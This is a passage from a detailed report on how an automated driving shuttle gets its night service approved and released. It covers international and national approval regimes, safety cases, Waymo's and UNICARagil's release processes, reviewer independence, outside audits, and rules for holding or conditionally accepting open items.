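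The choice of approach can change the verdict on the shuttle. At 40 km/h under a failed lamp, the shuttle could match a model of an attentive driver and still hit a pedestrian in a dark coat. But a careful driver would not be travelling at 40 km/h on a street where he can see only 16 m ahead. With the shuttle's reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², the highest speed v from which he could stop in time follows from

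0.5·v + v² / 8 = 16

which gives 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. The shuttle's limit of 30 km/h meets this stricter reading. The developer should present that calculation to the authority, because a comparison of reactions alone covers only the competent half of the standard.

### The guidance document of November 2026

WP.29 received the guidance document, WP.29-200-11, for its November 2026 session. It is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the two texts consistently, and it includes advice on providing evidence for the requirements. It covers the application and approval procedure; driving in normal, critical and failure situations; the SMS; test environments; the structure of the safety case; and monitoring after release. WP.29 will consider adopting it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical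 Regulation* (2026).

In the wording proposed during drafting, evidence mostly means a reasoned explanation supported by records. For the SMS, the records include the safety policy, training plans, and internal and external communication channels. The text also refers to existing standards, including China's national standards for functional safety and SOTIF. Much of what the shuttle's specialists have already produced should therefore be usable, but the homologation reviewer needs an index linking each paragraph of the regulation to a document.

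That index will have gaps that are not the developer's fault. In September 2026 Britain submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, showing that some requirements in sections 6 and 7 of the regulation have no specific check in section 8, and some checks have no corresponding requirement. Britain asked whether to align section 8, simplify it or remove it. Until the UN group decides, a developer should submit evidence for every requirement, including those without a check, and ask the authority in writing how it will handle checks that have no corresponding requirement.

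### Who reads the safety case, and what can they refuse?

| Rules | Reader of the safety case | What the reader can refuse | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The authority that grants the approval, with its technical service | Type approval | In force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority, with its technical service | Type approval or its extension | In force, amended in March 2026 |
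| China's GB 44721:2026 | Probably the industry ministry or a laboratory acting for it | Entry to the market | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The transport ministry and its agencies | Authorisation as a self-driving vehicle | Safety principles in draft |
| California's permits | Department of Motor Vehicles | A permit or a change to the ODD | In force |
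| US federal rules | Nobody before sale | Only an exemption from a vehicle standard | Voluntary guidance in preparation |

Under Regulation No. 185, the first authority to review a vehicle may be the only one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a question from Switzerland about paragraph 17, which requires authorities to have the necessary competence. Britain answered that this applies to authorities that grant approvals, not to those that receive them. The other countries that apply the regulation must then accept the approval. This spares the manufacturer repeated reviews, but a weak review by one authority can put a vehicle on the roads of many countries.

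The EU already has a similar system. The recitals to Regulation 2022/1426 state that performance requirements and tests are not enough for a system as complex as an ADS, and that the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its life. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) began an official series of explanations meant to make national practice more uniform. A later addendum (European Commission, 2025) covers the ODD and the tests that the authority itself conducts. Regulation 2026/481 amended the rules in March 2026. According to *EU ADS Type Approval*, kvynlim's personal notes on both regulations, an approval applies to a particular vehicle type, ADS feature, software version and ODD.

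China voted for GTR 26, and its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, goes further. The standard was published on 30 July 2026 and covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. For instance, if the person in a Level 3 vehicle does not take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes while coming to a safe stop. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's national standards build on the GTR with more detailed technical requirements and stricter rules for training and informing users. A manufacturer that has passed a European review can reuse its safety argument in China but should expect additional tests.

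Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorisation in addition to type approval. The Secretary of State for Transport can refuse it if the vehicle cannot drive itself safely and legally. The details depend on a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety to improve overall. The second aim resembles a positive risk balance, so a British application needs evidence about the shuttle's effect on everyone's safety as well as its driving. If nobody aboard is responsible for the driving, the operator needs a licence too.

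In the United States, the strictest reviewers are state agencies. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides where and under what conditions a driverless service may run, so Waymo needed its consent for an amended ODD in November 2025. In October 2023, the department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers.

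At the federal level, NHTSA opened a project on 31 July 2026 to update its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include the safety case, the safety management system, remote assistance and driverless deployment. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend that deadline. Because the guidance is voluntary, a manufacturer could ignore any chapter on safety cases and still sell the vehicle. However, a shuttle without a steering wheel may need an exemption if a vehicle standard assumes manual controls, and NHTSA can refuse to grant one.

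### Does approval leave too much uncertainty to the road?

An authority that approves a vehicle based on a safety argument, without a fixed pass mark, accepts that some of the risk is still unmeasured. The missing data then comes from driving on public roads, among pedestrians who never agreed to take part in a test.

No authority can avoid this uncertainty entirely. To meet its criterion on driving evidence alone, the shuttle would need to cover 30 million km without a serious injury to a pedestrian. A pass-or-fail track test would leave the same uncertainty, but nobody would have to record it. A safety case at least records what is still unknown, so the authority can limit the speed, route or weather conditions accordingly. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as the start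 of an evolving framework but not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

The objection does apply where the developer could have obtained the evidence earlier without endangering anyone. The shuttle's 7,500 track encounters with dummies take 625 hours, so an authority should not accept a promise to watch for late reactions in service instead. It can reasonably leave the rate of very rare events to later monitoring, provided someone has the data and the power to stop the service.

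Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, is more concerned about who examines the argument. It warned NHTSA that without an independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also wants objective criteria for the comparison with a human driver and insists that a safety case must not replace the existing vehicle standards. In its survey of 2,130 American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to show that a vehicle detects people and objects as well as a human driver. For the shuttle, a few confirmatory runs at night with a dark coat would come close to such a test.

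The manufacturers' association supports GTR 26 and the idea of a safety case but opposes having an authority review the case before deployment. It argues that NHTSA lacks the legal power for such a review, that no country has enough experts to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires, and that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no appeal procedure. It would rather have NHTSA audit documents and concentrate on vehicles already in service. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supports the draft's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements.

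The complaints about deadlines and appeals are fair, but regulators could fix those problems and still require a review before release. The shortage of experts is more serious, since even two careful reviewers of the same argument tend to find different mistakes. But an audit after release needs the same experts, and by the time they find a gap in the argument, the vehicles will have been on the road for months.

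The manufacturers agree with Consumer Reports that the draft lacks measurable criteria for the human benchmark. For now, they would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no better defined. Their criticism of the ban on causing collisions is stronger. Sensors can become blocked and people can behave unpredictably, so the ban, read literally, might require something no vehicle can achieve. Much depends on what "cause" means. A shuttle that hits something while driving too fast for the distance it can see has arguably caused the collision, while one that a cyclist hits from behind has not.

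The association also fears that lawyers for injured people could demand a company's safety case in American courts and quote every doubt its engineers recorded. It asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. A company that expects its list of defeaters to be read aloud in court has a reason to keep the list short, which would make the safety case worse. But complete secrecy would deprive injured people of the best evidence that the company knew about a danger. A narrower protection, covering only doubts that the company recorded and then resolved before release, would preserve more of the incentive to look for them.

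### Why the shuttle needs an extended approval

Suppose the shuttle is approved under EU Regulation 2022/1426 with an ODD limited to daylight. Darkness is outside that ODD, and the approval is based on daylight tests with the old cameras. The homologation reviewer should therefore reject a project manager's suggestion to treat the night service as a timetable change for an already approved vehicle.

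EU type-approval law distinguishes two kinds of amendment. A revision updates the documents when the authority needs no new inspections or tests. An extension is necessary when the authority needs further inspections or tests, or when the information on the certificate itself changes. Moving a stop by 20 m might require only a revision, but the night service needs an extension because the authority has to assess new cameras, new software and a new ODD. If the authority considers the changes too great for an extension, it can require a new approval.

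This graded procedure partly meets the manufacturers' request for a practical way to change an ODD without complete recertification. It works only if the approved conditions are precise. If the current approval defines daylight as the time between sunrise and sunset, the existing 16:30 departure is already outside the approval in December, when the sun sets at 16:10. On a stormy June afternoon, the street may be dark while the service is still legal. For the extension, the developer should define the conditions by the light level that the shuttle already measures for its 30 km/h limit.

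A developer that applies before the software is finished may receive a certificate for a version that never goes into service, but waiting for the final version may leave the shuttles in the depot for months. A sensible compromise is to discuss the test plan with the authority early, submit the frozen baseline, and agree in advance which later changes need another review. Both sides then know whether the approval still applies after a minor change, such as a corrected spelling mistake on the passenger display.

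A different problem arises if another company supplies the complete ADS. In October 2026, Britain and its approval authority presented initial ideas for approving an ADS as a separate unit, so that several vehicle manufacturers could use it without repeating every assessment. They also noted that the requirements would be hard to divide, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could be unclear. They suggested testing the unit in complete vehicles. This matters because the shuttle's ADS, if fitted to a heavier minibus, might detect the pedestrian at the same distance and still stop too late.

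### The homologation closure list

The approval for driving does not replace the ordinary approvals for parts such as brakes and lamps. WP.29 amended about 90 existing regulations in June 2026 so that they also suit vehicles with an ADS, including some without controls for a driver. For the night service, the reviewer's list could look like this:

| Record | What it must show | Insufficient if |
|---|---|---|
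| List of applicable rules | The rules in force in this country on the planned first night | It relies on Regulation No. 185 before its entry into force. |
| SMS audit | A valid result that covers the developer's current organisation | The auditor read the policy but followed no real decision. |
| Index of requirements | A document for every paragraph, with open questions to the authority | It omits requirements for which the rules contain no check. |
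| Safety case and independent review | The same version that the company's specialists signed | The authority received an older version. |
| Evidence on test environments | Comparisons with real night drives | The authority accepted the simulation for daylight only. |
| Comparison with a competent and careful driver | The method, the data and the choice of speed | It compares only reaction times. |
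| Confirmatory test results | The authority's findings and an explanation of every difference | Nobody has explained a shorter detection distance. |
| Approvals for cybersecurity, software updates and vehicle parts | Valid certificates that cover the new cameras | A certificate names the old cameras. |
| Extended type approval | The night ODD, the cameras and the exact software version | The application is complete but the authority has not decided. |
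| Permission to operate | This route, these hours and the carriage of passengers | The city has approved daytime trips only. |
| Conditions set by the authorities | An owner and a working safeguard for each | A speed limit exists on the certificate but not in the software. |
| Plan for reports to the authority | A named person, deadlines and access to the data | The only person responsible works office hours. |

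The developer can prepare almost everything on this list but does not control when the authorities decide. If an official writes on Friday that she expects to sign the extension on Monday, the reviewer cannot close the gate for a Saturday night release. The reviewer can use the weekend to compare the draft certificate with the release baseline, since a wrong software number is much easier to correct before the certificate is signed.

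## How do separate sign-offs become one release decision?

A week before the planned first night, the shuttle's developer may hold five sign-offs, several of them conditional. No specialist has judged whether all the conditions can be met at once, or whether the remaining risks are acceptable together. Companies rarely publish how they make that judgement. Two detailed accounts exist, one from Waymo about its commercial service and one from a German research project about its prototypes.

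### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues describe the criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release.

| Criterion | Evidence | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Analyses of hazards from faults, insufficient functions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse | Complete analyses, and a remedy for every cause above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | Known vulnerabilities, rated by difficulty of attack and possible harm | Treatment or escalation of every substantial risk |
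| Verification and validation | Test results for each requirement | A pass, or an analysis of the risk from not passing |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start | A minimum score against a reference driver in each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions and near misses | Rates per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
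| Impeded progress | Improper stops, breakdowns in service and slow driving | Target rates, including for stops near fast roads |
| Traffic rules | Scenario tests and road data | Minimum scores, and target rates for priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and riders, drawn from all the criteria | A qualitative judgement against targets |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios with a high potential for injury | Good coverage, good driving and few newly discovered scenarios |
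| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs from road driving and simulation | A decision on each bug, based on the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Approval and a deadline for every risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Reports from vehicles in service | Prompt action on new risks, up to suspending the service |

Some of these criteria concern how thorough the work has been, not how well the vehicle drives. For system safety, for example, reviewers check how much of the planned analysis is complete and how far they can trust it.

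The criteria also share evidence, so twelve favourable results are not twelve independent confirmations. For example, a near miss with a cyclist can count towards predicted collision risk, the review of vulnerable road users and the high-severity assessment.

Privacy and vehicle approval are not among the twelve criteria, so a developer that copied them would need separate sign-offs for both. Waymo holds parallel reviews of whether its operations and incident teams are ready, and may add another for a new set of sensors. New criteria usually start as background information and become part of the formal review once they prove useful.

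Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, because they think industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo examines but not which result would stop a release.

### Who decides at Waymo?

Each method's owner, a technical expert, recommends targets before the evaluation starts. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns the recommendations into a proposal, which the Safety Board approves or changes. Setting the targets in advance makes them harder to relax after a disappointing result.

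Once a candidate release is ready, the owners write reports on it and present them in person. The steering committee considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. Executives from safety, engineering and product sit on this board, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020).

If the signals conflict, the board has to use its judgement. No criterion has formal priority, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases in the past. The board can also approve a release with limits, such as excluding driving in dense fog, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's mileage or allowing fewer miles in a city with less certain weather.

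The method owners check that the safety case, which others write, describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues do not explain how the board resolves a split among its members, or what happens to an owner's objection after the board overrules it.

### UNICARagil's five stages

The research project UNICARagil built four driverless prototypes from scratch, including a shuttle and a taxi, and demonstrated them on a test track in May 2023. Three of them carried passengers. The team could not rely on a proven base vehicle, so it extended permission in small steps, which Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024) describe in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*:

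1. A person drives the prototype on a test site at up to about 5 km/h.
2. A person drives it on a test site without that speed limit.
3. The automated functions drive in a controlled environment, with a safety driver ready to take over.
4. The team rehearses the demonstration without guests.
5. The prototype drives in front of the public on a test track.

While the vehicles were still at the concept stage, the partners agreed which documents each stage would require. Some covered the whole vehicle, such as the hazard analysis, the safety case and the operating instructions. Others covered single components, such as the family vehicle's boarding lift, which the other prototypes did not have. If a stage was late, the team could see which document was delaying it.

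Safety engineers analysed the hazards and gave the developers a first set of requirements. The developers built and tested their components within the limits of the current stage, then recorded the known weaknesses, the fallback functions and the test results. The safety engineers compared these records with the requirements and returned any that fell short. If the records met the requirements, the developer formally released the component.

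A certification agency attended tests, reviewed the safety analyses and recommended for or against release. A release committee made the final decision and had to judge whether the residual risk was acceptable for that stage.

One function under study, called "safe halt", was supposed to stop a vehicle safely after a failure. Because it was experimental, the team could not count it as a safeguard and had to treat it as a possible cause of hazards. The team relied partly on track marshals who could stop any prototype by radio.

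Loba and colleagues report that making people personally responsible for documents got them delivered on time. The written limitations exposed weak designs before anyone built them into a vehicle. Developers from different fields also meant different things by "safe", and they discovered this only by working through the requirements together.

The amount of paperwork was harder to get right. Testing stalled when an early stage required too many documents, but with too few, the committee could not tell whether the safeguards worked. For the public demonstration, the file for each prototype was about 700 pages long. At two minutes a page, one committee member would need about 23 hours to read it. Loba and colleagues nevertheless insist that the committee review the file thoroughly rather than rely on the agency's recommendation alone.

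The process's designers drew these lessons themselves, without a comparison project, and the vehicles ran only on a track. The process also left cybersecurity and conflicts between designs for later work, so it might have missed the delay that message authentication added to the shuttle's brakes. Its best idea for the shuttle is to agree at the start what the release file will contain, before anyone knows which document will be inconvenient.

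### Must every gate pass?

Under the simplest decision rule, the company sets conditions in advance and releases the vehicle only if the evidence meets all of them. A specialist with a veto can also block a release for a reason that nobody foresaw when writing the conditions. Under Waymo's rule, a senior body weighs all the results and may approve a release even if one is weak.

Suppose a release's only serious flaw is in its cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity reviewer has a 90% chance of finding it. If the release must pass every gate, or if she has a veto, the flaw gets through 10% of the time. If three votes out of five were enough, it would get through every time, because the other four specialists would have no reason to object. If a senior body decides, it may do as well as the strict rules or as badly as the vote, depending on whether its members understand her objection.

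Strict rules have a cost. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound releases, and does so independently, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

It rises to 46% with twelve criteria. Delaying a release can cause harm if the release contains a repair for vehicles already on the road. Waymo's preference for judgement is therefore understandable, especially as several of its criteria are qualitative and overlap.

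But results can be weighed against each other only if they bear on the same hazard. Suppose the shuttle's new cameras detect pedestrians much earlier than the SOTIF reviewer requires, but a flaw in the cameras' service port has not been fixed. An intruder could use that port to hide pedestrians from the shuttle, and the good detection results would then no longer apply. A points system would hide this problem. Scores of 95, 98, 40, 90 and 92 average a respectable 83, even though the 40 reflects the unfixed flaw.

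A strong result in one speciality can sometimes support the sign-off in another, but only through a new argument. Earlier detection leaves more time before the backup brake must act, so the functional safety engineer could recalculate her limit and perhaps accept a slower brake, but not one that might fail to engage at all. Fewer injuries cannot make up for unlawful filming or a missing approval.

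The law and the standards limit what a senior board can override. It cannot overrule an approval authority, and at ASIL C or D it cannot claim to follow ISO 26262 without a positive functional safety assessment.

The shuttle's release should have to pass every gate, and each specialist should be able to object on new grounds. If management thinks an objection is mistaken, a second specialist in the same field should examine it by an agreed date. The senior body should be free to refuse or restrict the release, but not to approve it with an open hazard because the other results are good.

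### Conditions that compete for the same people

Even when every gate has passed, the senior body still has to check whether the accepted measures are workable together. The functional safety assessor accepted a manual brake test before each shift, and the cybersecurity reviewer accepted a locked service port that someone has to inspect. If the brake test takes eight minutes per shuttle and the inspection takes two, twenty shuttles need 200 minutes of work. Two technicians who arrive an hour before the first departure have 120 minutes between them, enough for only 12 shuttles.

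The cybersecurity plan also relies on technicians being able to drive out to any shuttle that has lost its link to the operations centre, which they cannot do while they are testing brakes. Each condition was reasonable when the specialist wrote it, but to meet both, the developer has to hire more technicians, start with fewer shuttles or finish the automatic brake test first. Before the release meeting, somebody should add up the staff, time and equipment that all the conditions require.

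### Who may accept residual risk?

Specialists can estimate and explain the residual risk, but they should not accept it on the company's behalf. The person who accepts it must be able to postpone the service, pay for a repair and answer for the consequences. A project manager who will miss a target if the shuttle stays in the depot is a poor choice.

Motional, a robotaxi developer owned largely by Hyundai, assigns the release decision to a Safety Review Board of leaders from across the company (*Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, 2026). The board accepts residual risk, approves safety cases and decides whether software, hardware changes and services may go ahead. The board at the self-driving truck company Aurora (2022) can approve operations, attach conditions to them or postpone them.

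A board knows more than one executive, but its members can later disagree about who accepted what. The shuttle's developer should therefore have its board discuss the risk and one named executive sign off on it. That executive should be allowed to accept late reactions to pedestrians up to the limit the company set before testing, but not to raise that limit because the opening date is near.

An outside reviewer cannot take over this responsibility. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), British guidance for test sites and others who review trials, distinguishes between accepting that a trial may go ahead and certifying that it is safe. The organisation that runs the trial remains responsible for managing its risks.

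### What the signatures must name

"Approved for night service" is too vague to be useful after an accident. An invented release record for the shuttle could contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Version numbers of the software, cameras, maps, vehicle hardware and settings |
| Permitted use | City route at night, dry roads, up to 40 km/h, or 30 km/h in poor light |
| Sign-offs | Each specialist's name, the claim she judged, the evidence she read and the date |
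| Conditions | For each one, an owner, an expiry date and what happens if it fails |
| Residual risk | Estimates for the known hazards, their uncertainty, and the limits of the search for unknown ones |
| Dissent | A test engineer wants another month of winter driving because low temperatures may slow the cameras |
| Answer to the dissent | The SOTIF reviewer cites tests at −10 °C; the service stops below that temperature |
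| Decision | Release, with reasons and the name of the executive who accepts the risk |

The test engineer should write his own entry, including the evidence that would change his mind. If his manager summarises it as "some concerns about winter", the executive cannot judge it. He should also see the answer to his entry before the executive signs, because he may know, for example, that the cold tests used a different camera.

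The people who monitor the service can use a record of dissent to decide what to look for, though the record does not prove that the majority was wrong. If the cameras do slow down in January, nobody will have to rediscover the problem.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss only 1%. This is true only if their errors are independent. Let p be the share of flaws that each misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

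p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

For p = 10%, this gives 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

Shared evidence is an obvious cause of correlation. Imagine 1,000 flaws, of which 80 are invisible to anyone who relies on a particular simulation report. Both reviewers rely on it and miss all 80. Each also misses 20 of the other 920, independently of the other. Each has then missed 100, or 10%, as before. The expected number that both miss is

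80 + 920 × (20/920)² ≈ 80.4

so together they miss 8%, eight times the figure for independent reviewers. A third reviewer who reads the same report would still leave about 80 flaws. Someone who works from the original test logs and misses as many as 30% of flaws of every kind would reduce the number to about 24. For the shuttle's next signature, a less skilled reviewer with different evidence may be worth more than another expert with the same report.

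People who work separately can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The shuttle's SOTIF reviewer, functional safety engineer and approval authority all base their sign-offs on the same finding that the cameras detect a pedestrian in a dark coat under a failed lamp from 16 m away. If someone marked the track wrongly and the true distance is 12 m, all three sign-offs are wrong, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h even after slowing to 30 km/h. A second team should repeat a shared measurement like this with its own equipment.

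Two reviewers' separate lists also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. If the reviewers work independently and find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁·n₂/m. In the European argument about vertical distances between aircraft, the reviewers listed 15 and 18 fallacies, with four in common. The estimated total is about 68, so more than half might have remained after both reviews. This estimate is unreliable because only four findings were shared, and some of the reported fallacies may not have been real flaws. But if the reviewers tended to notice the same flaws, the true total would be higher.

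### Schedule pressure and diffusion of responsibility

A second signature can make both signers less careful. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of flaws when working alone, but 35% when she expects a colleague to catch what she overlooks. Two such reviewers together miss about 12% of flaws even if their errors are independent, which is more than the 10% one reviewer misses alone.

Something similar happened before the loss of the Nimrod. The official review found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without having read the manufacturer's reports. The officials responsible for the aircraft relied on both companies. Everyone signed off, and each sign-off made the others look better founded than they were.

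Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets recommended against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the company's management reversed it. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition. A rule that every written objection must reach the final decision-maker would have addressed that failure.

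The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the usual explanation for the Challenger launch, that schedule pressure led managers to knowingly break safety rules. In her account, NASA had seen damaged booster seals on earlier flights and gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. If she is right, separate reporting lines would not have been enough, because the people at the end of each line had become used to the same warning. The automated shuttle's developer should therefore count how often it extends a temporary condition. For example, a manual brake test meant to last six weeks needs a fresh review when someone asks for a third extension.

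Reporting lines still matter because a specialist whose bonus depends on the opening date has a reason to interpret doubtful results favorably. ISO 26262 defines levels of independence to limit this bias. Motional also lets employees report concerns anonymously and has a "red button" process for stopping work immediately. These channels help only if people trust them, and the company's report does not state how often anyone has used them.

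Complete separation would also have disadvantages. In the UNICARagil project, safety engineers found problems because they worked closely with the developers. The shuttle's specialists can also work closely with its developers, as long as someone who did not help choose the design makes the final assessment.

### What outside audits cover

An outside assessor is under less pressure from the release schedule, though the developer usually chooses and pays the assessor. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. The assessors read Waymo's policies on writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. They also spent several days watching remote assistance operations. They confirmed that both programmes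 followed industry best practice and that the safety case programme met ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases.

The audit is useful evidence that Waymo does what its documents describe. The announcement mentions no vehicle tests in the audit, no verdict on a particular software release and no weaknesses that the assessors found. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Waymo researchers Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025) assess separately, for each claim, whether a proper process exists and whether the company has applied it, as well as the state of the evidence. An audit of a programme mainly assesses the process.

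The assessment standard was not entirely external either. On 14 October 2025, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published its best practice for assessing safety cases, which it presents as a way to find gaps and judge uncertainty (AVSC, 2025). Waymo is a member (Blanco, 2025), and all members must agree before the group publishes a best practice (SAE Update, 2024). Waymo could therefore have blocked any requirement it was unwilling to meet. This makes passing less impressive, although the requirements may still be good, and companies that know the subject have to write them.

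An earlier TÜV SÜD review did include vehicle tests. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that the assessors took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the vehicles could recognise instructions from police officers. But Waymo's recall of November 2026 was partly about police hand signals. The tests may have been sound for the software and gestures they covered, but they could not establish that later versions would work or that the vehicles would recognise every officer's way of signalling.

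Aurora's audit went further into the claims. Edge Case, an American safety consultancy, spent three months in 2026 reviewing the structure of the whole safety case and examining claims of its own choosing in detail. Its announcement does not include the number of claims it examined. In 2022 Aurora's case for driving without an operator had almost 500 claims. If ten of 500 claims were unsound and an assessor picked 50 at random, she would miss all ten about 35% of the time. She could do better by picking the claims that the case depends on most. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case states that he has no influence on its choice of projects or the content of its reports.

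Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, has an outside assessor review the evidence for each claim. This avoids the sampling problem but costs more, and the result still depends on the assessor's method. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, a 2026 paper, describes systematic methods for this work as underdeveloped.

An audit affects the release decision most when the company commits to it beforehand. In 2024, the truck developer Gatik promised not to start driverless operations until independent assessors were satisfied, according to TTNews' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit*. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the American advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, would have regulators ask every applicant whether its safety case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors.

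The shuttle's developer should put the scope of its audit into the contract. The assessor should examine the night baseline, choose for herself which claims to check, read original test logs and attend night tests. She should also be free to publish unfavourable findings, since the executive deciding whether to sign learns little from a report that can contain only good news.

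## When should release or publication be held?

Some items on the closure lists will still be open when the shuttle's managers meet to decide on the night release. The night service might never start if every open item stopped the release, but managers who judge each item as it comes up will be tempted to treat anything that threatens the opening date as minor. The developer should therefore agree on a rule while the opening date is still far away. The rule below combines requirements with company practice and is not quoted from a standard.

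### Four kinds of open item

| Kind of item | Example from the shuttle | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks a law. | The authority has not signed the extended approval. | Hold the unlawful activity |
| It leaves a claim unsupported. | Nobody knows how quickly the shuttle notices a frozen image from a new camera. | Hold every use that depends on the claim |
| A restriction on use can contain it. | The tests in rain are unfinished. | Conditional acceptance for dry roads |
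| It is only clerical. | A test report gives the laboratory's old address. | Release, with a date for the correction |

The team should ask about the law first, because no restriction that the company invents can replace a missing permission.

A restriction can address a weakness only if the team knows the conditions in which the weakness occurs, as it does with wet roads. A camera may freeze on any street and at any speed, so the team cannot define similar conditions for frozen images. A restriction also narrows the top claim of the safety case.

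An item is clerical only if correcting it could not change anyone's decision. Suppose a test report names software version 4.2 and the release baseline contains 4.3. Someone may have mistyped the number, or the engineers may have tested the wrong version. The item counts as an unsupported claim until somebody compares the report with the test log. The same mismatch on the approval certificate is a legal problem, because the certificate does not cover the software in the shuttle.

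If two specialists disagree about which kind of item they have, the stricter view should apply until they agree. This will delay some harmless releases, but checking a version number takes minutes.

Waymo's practice is less rigid. Waymo requires approval and a deadline for every risk above "very low", as Favarò and colleagues describe, but does not sort these risks by kind. This allows for risks that don't fit neatly into one category, but the result depends more on who approves them.

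### What a condition needs

Every condition needs an owner, a date, an enforceable limit and a consequence if the owner misses the date. Without a consequence, a missed date will probably just be extended. Suppose technicians disconnect the service port of every new camera until the supplier has repaired the software. The head of the workshop owns the condition, which expires on 30 April. The shuttle will not start a trip if it detects a connection at the port. If the repair is not ready on 30 April, the night service stops.

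The date matters less for the restriction to dry roads, because the evidence for dry roads is complete. The service can keep that restriction for years, and missing the date only delays driving in rain.

Automatic limits are preferable to instructions because people forget. Suppose the night staff have six conditions to carry out by hand and manage each of them on 99% of nights. If the lapses are independent, the staff manage all six on

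0.99^6 ≈ 94%

of nights, so at least one condition lapses about every 17 nights.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* from September 2024, which followed the Cruise crash described below, is a model for setting conditions on a whole service. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report the metrics and thresholds it used to judge safety. It also had to name the benchmarks it needed to meet before maintaining or expanding its operations, and the benchmarks that would require it to reduce operations. NHTSA could demand the reports every 60 days, extend the two-year order by up to a year, and go to court over a breach. Cruise could choose many of the benchmarks itself, which weakened the order, but a company will find it harder to dismiss a bad result if it has already said that the result would require it to reduce its service.

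### The decision on the night release

Suppose each speciality has one open item on the day of the meeting. All the details are invented.

| Speciality | Open item | Missing evidence | Decision | What would lift the hold or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | A new camera may freeze on an old image after a restart. | Proof that the shuttle notices within 100 ms | Hold the night service | Clean fault tests on the release baseline and a positive assessment |
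| SOTIF | Tests with wet lenses and reflections are unfinished. | Detection distances in rain | Conditional acceptance for dry roads | Results that meet the criteria in rain, and a new sign-off |
| Cybersecurity | The camera's service port accepts altered software, and technicians have just disconnected it. | Confirmation that the attack no longer works | Hold the night service | A retest in which the attack no longer works, and proof that nobody has altered the installed software |
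| Privacy | A firm that labels video has no data-processing contract. | The signed contract | Hold the delivery of video to that firm | The signed contract |
| Homologation | The authority has not decided on the extension. | A certificate for the night ODD, the new cameras and the software | Hold the night service | The certificate, once someone has compared it with the baseline |

Three of the five items are reasons to hold the night service. The missing certificate alone would be enough, but the team should record the other two holds as well. Otherwise someone may start the service as soon as the certificate arrives. When the cybersecurity retest succeeds, that hold becomes a conditional acceptance, which requires the port to stay disconnected.

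The missing contract prevents the labelling firm from receiving daytime video, because the law does not distinguish between day and night. No shuttle has to stop because of the missing contract.

Daytime service can continue because it runs on a separate baseline, which uses the old cameras and has its own sign-offs and a valid approval. In the UNICARagil project, Loba and colleagues likewise kept testing within the limits of the approved stage while preparing the next one.
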